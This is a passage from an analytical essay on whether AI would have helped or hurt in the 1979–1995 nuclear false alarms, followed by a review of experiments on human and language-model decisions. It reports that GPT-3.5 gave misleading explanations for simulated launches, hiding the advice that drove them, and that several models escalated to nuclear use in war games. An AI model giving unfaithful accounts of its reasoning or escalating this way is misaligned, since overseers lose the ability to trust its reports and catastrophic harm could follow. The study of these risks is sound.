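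The message-tracing programs in Hart and Goldwater's list of repairs would not have caught the simulated attack, because NORAD's computers had passed on the false data unaltered.

Even secret keys would not have stopped the two leaks of March 1980, because the test data came from a real radar and a real satellite ground station, which would have had valid keys. The test data would also have needed a marker that stayed with them through every later calculation. On 5 March, a radar computer matched a simulated target to a real one, so the software would have had to mark the combined track as a test too.

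### 1980: an error after the analysis

Better analysis would have made no difference in June 1980, because the missile count became wrong only after the analysis, when the minicomputer put it into a message. A perfect classifier would have reported zero missiles, and the faulty equipment would still have changed the zero to 200.

A simple rule in SAC's software could have caught the error by automating the comparison that duty officers later had to make. If a message reports missiles but working satellites show no launches, the display should mark the message as inconsistent. This rule needs no training data. Messmer also credits rules-based systems with making consistent decisions that people can replicate. An officer could see at once why a message had been marked.

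The summary program would have been the most dangerous of the three. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig asks readers to imagine that the officers had seen an assessment from a "presumably sophisticated AI algorithm" instead of random numbers. They would probably have found the assessment harder to dismiss. He adds that a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the software had produced its assessment.

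The crude display helped the officers in 1980. A count that jumped from 2 to 200, and later a report of 220 missiles that had already landed, looked like a fault. A program that writes fluent text could have turned the same numbers into a plausible story in which submarines fired first and a larger attack from land followed. Each sentence would have matched the data, but officers would have found it much harder to notice the oddness that made them suspicious.

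The telephone calls could have become less useful too. On 3 June, NORAD's screens received data by a different route from SAC's, so its officers could tell SAC that there were no missiles. If both command posts had relied on one program that drew on the same corrupted messages, they would have had the same false information, and calling each other would not have revealed the error.

Podvig's argument is strongest against a program that gives only a conclusion. A different design could have displayed "NORAD's message reports 2,020 missiles, but no satellite or radar has detected any," which would have been clearer than anything on SAC's screens in 1980. Officers may also be harder to mislead than he fears, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found military participants less prone to automation bias than the general public.

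### 1983: a reflection missing from the training data

Oko's software was already a classifier, although programmers had written its rules by hand, and it gave the false attack its highest reliability rating. A machine-learning classifier could have made the same mistake because of distribution shift. Its score measures how well a signal fits the patterns in its training data, and a reflection unlike any in that data can still fit the pattern for a missile very well.

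Much depends on how often similar reflections had appeared before. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, give a formula for the chance that a rare kind of case is missing from the training data altogether:

*chance that it is missing = (1 − p)^n*

Here *p* is the share of cases that are of the rare kind, and *n* is the number of cases in the training data. Suppose a reflection like the one in 1983 occurred on one day in 500. The satellites could not see the operational American missile bases until 1981, so Soviet engineers had at most about two years of useful recordings. With 730 days of data, there is a 23 percent chance of having no such reflection, and the average number of examples is about 1.5. With 15 years of data, the chance falls to about 0.002 percent and the average rises to 11.

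These figures are too favourable if the reflections clustered around the equinox, because the classifier would learn less from several examples in the same week than from examples in different years. But they show why a model trained in 1983 might have failed on a signal that a later one could filter out. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had gained more than 15 years of experience and an "enviable database of natural phenomena".

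A NASA project gives some idea of how well this can work. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes software that uses data from lightning detectors on two weather satellites to find bolides, which are very bright meteors. The software had to reject lightning and glints of sunlight from the Earth's surface. A meteor usually moves in a straight line and fades quickly after its peak, while a glint lasts longer and its apparent position wanders.

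The project's first detector used six hand-designed filters. It typically produced more than 50 detections per satellite every day, many of them false, and sometimes far more when there were many glints. People sorted these detections into meteors and mistakes, and the team used the results to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. This reduced the false detections considerably, but people still had to check the rest. Smith and colleagues recommended that the checkers ignore the classifier's score to avoid bias.

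The comparison suggests that a trained model could have done better than Oko's rules. But NASA had plenty of real meteors to learn from, had time for the checks, and lost little if it missed one. Soviet engineers had recordings of American missile tests but none of an attack.

They would also have had to be careful about location. The United States held its ICBM tests mainly at Vandenberg in California, not at the operational silos in Montana, so almost every real missile in the Soviet recordings would have come from a test range, and every bright signal over Montana would have been false. A classifier that used location could have learned that signals from Montana were never missiles. It would have correctly rejected Petrov's alarm, but it would also have rejected a real attack launched from there.

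Motion is a safer clue. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that some Chinese researchers have proposed combining several scans within a "prediction gate", the area where a moving object should appear in the next scan. A missile should keep appearing in its gates as it climbs, while sunlight on a cloud should stay roughly where it is. Oko's checks may already have included something similar, but nobody has published the full list.

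The combining program could have added little during Petrov's first ten minutes, because the radars could not yet have detected even a real attack. A badly designed program would have counted the lack of radar detections as evidence against an attack, which would have given the right answer that night for the wrong reason. A better program would have calculated when each radar should first detect the missiles and waited until then to give an answer.

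Of the four alarms, the 1983 one makes the strongest case for using AI. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in early warning, partly because it can process large amounts of data quickly. A well-trained classifier might have stopped this alarm before Petrov heard the siren.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the opposite lesson, that the alarm could have triggered a nuclear war "if an AI had been in control". This is true of an AI that could launch missiles on a satellite report alone, but it is equally true of a switch wired to Oko's output. The paper also assumes that a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed on the warning, which Podvig disputes. An AI that only classified signals would at worst have repeated Oko's mistake, and the decision would still have been up to Petrov's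 superiors.

### 1995: a real rocket and a missing letter

A classifier that reported a missile in January 1995 would have been partly right. A large rocket was in the air, and the visible part of its flight closely matched a Trident's. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was bigger than the research rockets the Russian crews knew, so it would probably have been missing from the training data. A classifier that had to choose among familiar types would probably have chosen the Trident.

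Engineers could have let the system answer "unknown". That would have been more accurate, but an unknown rocket near Norway would still have worried the General Staff.

The combining program would have had one radar track heading north and no satellite reports of launches from the American missile fields. To calculate the probability of an attack, it would have needed an estimate of how likely an American blinding strike was. There were no examples of one to learn from, so the estimate would have had to come from military planners. If they feared such a strike, the program's result would have reflected that fear.

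Norway's launch notice could have changed the result. A modern language model could extract the dates, hours and impact areas from an ordinary diplomatic letter, and a simple program could then compare them with the predicted impact point within seconds of the engine burning out. This would have been much faster than relying on officers to remember a letter from the previous month.

But software could not have used a letter that apparently never reached the warning system. AI could have helped only if someone had connected the diplomatic mail to that system, and reliably forwarding letters would have provided most of the same benefit.

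A matching notice also should not remove a track from the screen. The notice covered seven hours a day for 27 days, and an attacker who knew about it could have launched from nearby waters during those hours. The program could reasonably have lowered its estimate of the chance of an attack, but officers should still have seen the rocket.

### What 99.9 percent accuracy means

The four alarms are only a tiny part of what a classifier would have had to deal with. In 1979, American officers held 1,622 missile display conferences, counting both the routine ones and those on possible threats, and none was about a real attack. Suppose a classifier had judged every case and been right 99.9 percent of the time:

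*1,622 × 0.001 ≈ 1.6 false attack reports a year*

That is hardly an improvement on what happened in 1979, when two false alarms, the falling rocket body in October and the simulated attack in November, each led to a threat assessment conference.

The number of signals is much larger now. The U.S. Space Force says the unit responsible for American missile warning tracked "tens of thousands of infrared events" in the two years to July 2025. With 10,000 events a year, the same classifier would produce ten false attack reports a year.

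To make only one false report in a century at the 1979 rate of conferences, the classifier would have to be right about 99.9994 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that it was this accurate, engineers would need about 490,000 test cases without a single false report, equivalent to 300 years of conferences at that rate.

Accuracy can also be misleading. A program that always output "no attack" would have been right in all 1,622 cases but useless. Engineers need to measure missed attacks separately, which they can do only by simulating attacks.

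False reports that average 1.6 a year could also come in clusters. A classifier that fails on one unusual reflection is likely to fail on the next one too. It might produce no false reports for three years and then five in a few minutes, as Oko did.

### When two sensors share a model

Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces false reports if their errors are unrelated. If each gives a false report in one case out of 1,000, both do so in one case out of a million. With 1,622 cases a year, that would happen about once in 600 years.

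Now suppose that engineers use one model to interpret the data from both sensors, and that this model fails in one case out of 10,000, producing a false report for both at once. The chance of a joint error is then:

*1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900*

Joint errors are now about 100 times more likely and would occur about once every six years. The shared model is ten times more reliable than either sensor, but it causes almost all of the joint errors, so improving the sensors would hardly reduce them.

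Buying two different models may not restore the lost independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) also found substantial risks of simultaneous errors in other kinds of machine learning, especially when models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying model.

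These studies did not test missile sensors. Satellite images and radar tracks are very different kinds of data, so models trained separately on them should have fewer errors in common than two language models answering the same question. The models could still share errors if engineers trained both on attacks generated by the same simulator, because a wrong assumption in the simulator about how missiles behave would affect both.

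Programs that people or AI agents write separately can also fail together. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote software to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

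When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. So a second program is worth having even if it is not fully independent, but engineers should not trust an error rate calculated by multiplying the two programs' rates.

Training models on separate data can restore more of their independence. Cohen and colleagues show that if two models learn from independent samples, the chance that both fail on a given case is the square of the chance that one does. Training the same model twice on the same data helps much less when the failure comes from a gap in that data. Two models trained on recordings without the kind of reflected sunlight that set off Petrov's alarm could both have reported missiles.

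Engineers could also keep the algorithms separate, with one assessing only the satellite data and another only the radar data, so that officers could still see whether two kinds of sensor agreed. This gives up some advantages of combining the data early, such as smoothing out noise, but that seems acceptable for a decision about nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom would count such separate algorithms as a sign that China requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. They found few such signs in Chinese journals and discussions, where researchers have shown much interest in using machine learning to combine sensor data.

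### The limits of four remembered cases

None of the four alarms was a real attack, so a useless program that always reports "no attack" would have been right every time. Replaying the alarms through a machine-learning system can show whether it would have raised a false alarm, but not whether it would have missed a real attack.

Four cases are also too few to show that a program is reliable. Even if it handled all four correctly, and they were a random sample of serious false alarms, its true failure rate could be as high as 53 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They are not a random sample, because people know about these four only because someone recognised each one as false and the story later came out. Alarms that software dismissed without telling anyone would be missing from the record, along with those that remain secret.

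The remedies look easier in hindsight than they were. Anyone can propose a check on test data after a test has reached the live screens, or collect pictures of reflections after one has set off an alarm. Engineers in 1978 would have had to choose which of many possible faults to guard against, with limited money and computers that were already too slow.

A replay also leaves out the faults that the software itself would introduce. NORAD's line check, too, was meant to make the system more reliable. Testing it against the simulated attack of November 1979 would have revealed nothing wrong, but seven months later it helped cause the next alarm.

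## How do people and language models behave when put in Petrov's position?

The Petrov-style experiment in *AI nuclear integration* was part of an undergraduate thesis. Its 113 volunteers worked through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they saw 25 warning indicators, such as North Korean communications suddenly going almost silent. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

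The control group saw only the indicators. The "robust AI" and "brittle AI" groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but the experimenter controlled its contents. After each of the first four crises, the volunteers learned whether North Korea had launched. The robust AI was roughly right all four times, while the brittle AI once rated the risk very high in a crisis with few signs of danger.

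In the fifth crisis the indicators showed little danger, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a first strike. In the control group, 8.8 percent launched, compared with 31.4 percent in the robust AI group and 9.1 percent in the brittle AI group.

### A difference of eight people

The only group sizes that fit these percentages and add up to 113 are 34, 35 and 44, so 3, 11 and 4 people launched. The main result therefore depends on eight extra launches. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the true difference could be from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

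Three people in the control group launched even though no AI urged them to and there was little sign of an attack. Some of them may have been careless or curious, since nothing real would happen if they launched. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than the percentage who launched in each.

The volunteers had some reason to trust an AI that had been right four times out of four, but its assessment used the same 25 indicators that they could see, so it had no extra information. Real warning software would usually process far more data than an officer could read, so deferring to it would make more sense. The thesis also had no group that received the same advice from a human analyst, so the volunteers may have been deferring to advice in general.

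The brittle AI result suggests that seeing a machine fail once can keep people from trusting it too much. But the earlier failure was very similar to the final test, since both times the AI reported a high risk when the indicators showed little danger. The experiment also never tested whether these volunteers would still believe a correct warning that the indicators did not support, so it is unclear whether they learned to judge the AI better or only to ignore it.

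Distrust may also matter less in an organisation with fixed procedures, as SAC's second bomber alert of June 1980 suggests.

### The same test on language models

The experimenter also gave the survey to two early OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each model ten times in each of the three conditions. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without an AI's advice. With the robust AI's advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. The GPT-4 result is less certain, because even if the advice had made no difference, all four launches would fall in the same condition about 9 percent of the time.

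GPT-3.5's explanations were often misleading. For five of its nine launches, the explanation described the indicators as high-risk and did not mention the AI's assessment. But GPT-3.5 never launched in the ten runs with the same indicators and no assessment, so the indicators were probably not the real reason.

This would be a serious problem if one program summarised another's warning for an officer. The summary could present the warning as if the sensor data supported it, and the officer would think there were two pieces of evidence when there was only one.

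### Friendly or hostile aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* tested automation bias in a simpler military task. Its participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave them advice, and they could change their answer.

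In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the paper estimates that the cadets gave up a correct answer 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

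The paper also seems to have counted some cadets as rejecting correct AI advice when they had already given the same answer. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust. But it counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should have been about 524 trials. The paper analysed 516, so it seems to have included rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed.

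The cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from an AI (6.5 percent of rounds) as when it came from a human (6.1 percent). This makes the lack of a human adviser in the Petrov-style experiment more important. The adviser's testing made more difference to the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way.

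According to earlier research cited in the paper, people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If the Space Force's false-track filter removes most of the false tracks that officers now see every day, the officers may come to trust the remaining tracks too much.

The aircraft experiment could not test the opposite danger, that people do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. In missile warning, this would mean missing a real attack.

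### Payne's crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a much more widely reported experiment, which had no human players. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

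By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The true number may be slightly lower, because his category for nuclear use includes two options that only threaten a strategic strike. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the game's random accidents escalated to full war.

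These games tested how the models escalated against a rival, not whether they could recognise a false alarm. In the scenario most like a missile warning, the prompt described credible evidence of an imminent nuclear attack and included the sentence "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." The models had no satellite or radar data to check this against. A model that struck first was acting on what the prompt presented as fact, whereas Petrov had to decide whether the warning was true. Computer Weekly also noted that the study did not directly evaluate automation bias.

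The random accidents came a little closer to Petrov's problem. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. But the more extreme move really happened in the game, while the missiles reported in 1983 did not exist.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result. The models did not see the numerical value of each option, but they saw the outcome of every turn, so some of their nuclear strikes may simply have been a good way to win.

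Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest another reason. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data. Panda and Reddie also stress that such games provide data about how language models behave, not how people would.

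Models chose nuclear options much less often when they answered one question at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. A version of Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

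The length of Payne's games explains part of the difference. They averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices for the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

*1 − 0.981^31 ≈ 0.45*

That is still less than half the rate Payne found. The remaining difference could come from the rules, the pressure in the scenarios or how each side reacted to the other.

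Payne's finding about deadlines is the most relevant to missile warning. GPT-5.2 crossed his threshold for nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline games also had more threatening scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, a model that seems cautious when it has plenty of time could give different advice when missiles are supposedly minutes away.

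### From volunteers to duty officers

Experiments with volunteers are good for testing whether a change in advice or experience affects decisions, but much worse for estimating how often a duty officer would make the same mistake. In the Petrov-style experiment, 68 percent of the volunteers said they had no significant relevant expertise, and only about ten had any military affiliation.

Each volunteer also had to decide alone whether to start a nuclear war, whereas Petrov reported to superiors who could still catch a mistake. The launch rates in the experiment therefore probably exaggerate the danger.

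But a chain of command can also make it harder to disagree with a machine. An officer who overruled approved software might have to justify it to an inquiry, whereas a volunteer could ignore the AI without answering to anyone. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes the related point that procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if individual officers are sceptical.

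The volunteers also expected crises far more often than a duty officer would, because they went through five in less than nine minutes. But officers could find a program's sudden failure harder to believe, because they may have months or years of good experience with it, while the volunteers had only four rounds.

The options people are given can also affect the results. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by political scientist Sharon Weiner in which more people declined to launch when the options explicitly included not launching than when they were all nuclear strikes. The Petrov-style experiment offered only yes or no, so its launch rates can't be compared directly with those from surveys that offer several kinds of strike.

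Virtual reality can make the setting more realistic. Weiner and Moritz Kütt used it to put people in a simulated nuclear crisis, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Their participants in late 2021 were Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. A headset can add noise, urgency and people giving advice, but participants still know the attack isn't real.

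It is unclear how much training would help. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues that the biases that affect supermarket purchases may also affect military and civilian leaders in a nuclear crisis. The cadets' lower error rate suggests that training can reduce at least one such bias, but people who choose a military academy may have differed from the public before they arrived.

### From one model to the next

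The language models in the Petrov-style experiment are several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with recent ones. GPT-4 launched less often than GPT-3.5, but this is weak evidence that newer models would be safer still. GPT-4 was run only ten times, so its true launch rate could have been anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

The tendency to escalate has persisted across successive language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later study of 12 models, including some designed to reason at length before answering, found similar behaviour. Payne's 2026 results fit this pattern. But all of these studies used simulated conflicts, and a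 tendency to escalate in them does not show how well a model would compare a warning with contradictory sensor data.

The details change much more easily. In the five-model war game, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated most. A company could therefore change a model's behaviour considerably by retraining it, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

Even a single version of a model can answer the same question inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, reordering the answer options each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A difference between two model generations may therefore be noise unless researchers have tested both many times.

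Results about people can go out of date too. The public took the aircraft test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that the three-year gap hardly matters because the average person still knows little about AI. This argument is less convincing for university-educated people under 26, many of whom probably started using language models during that time.
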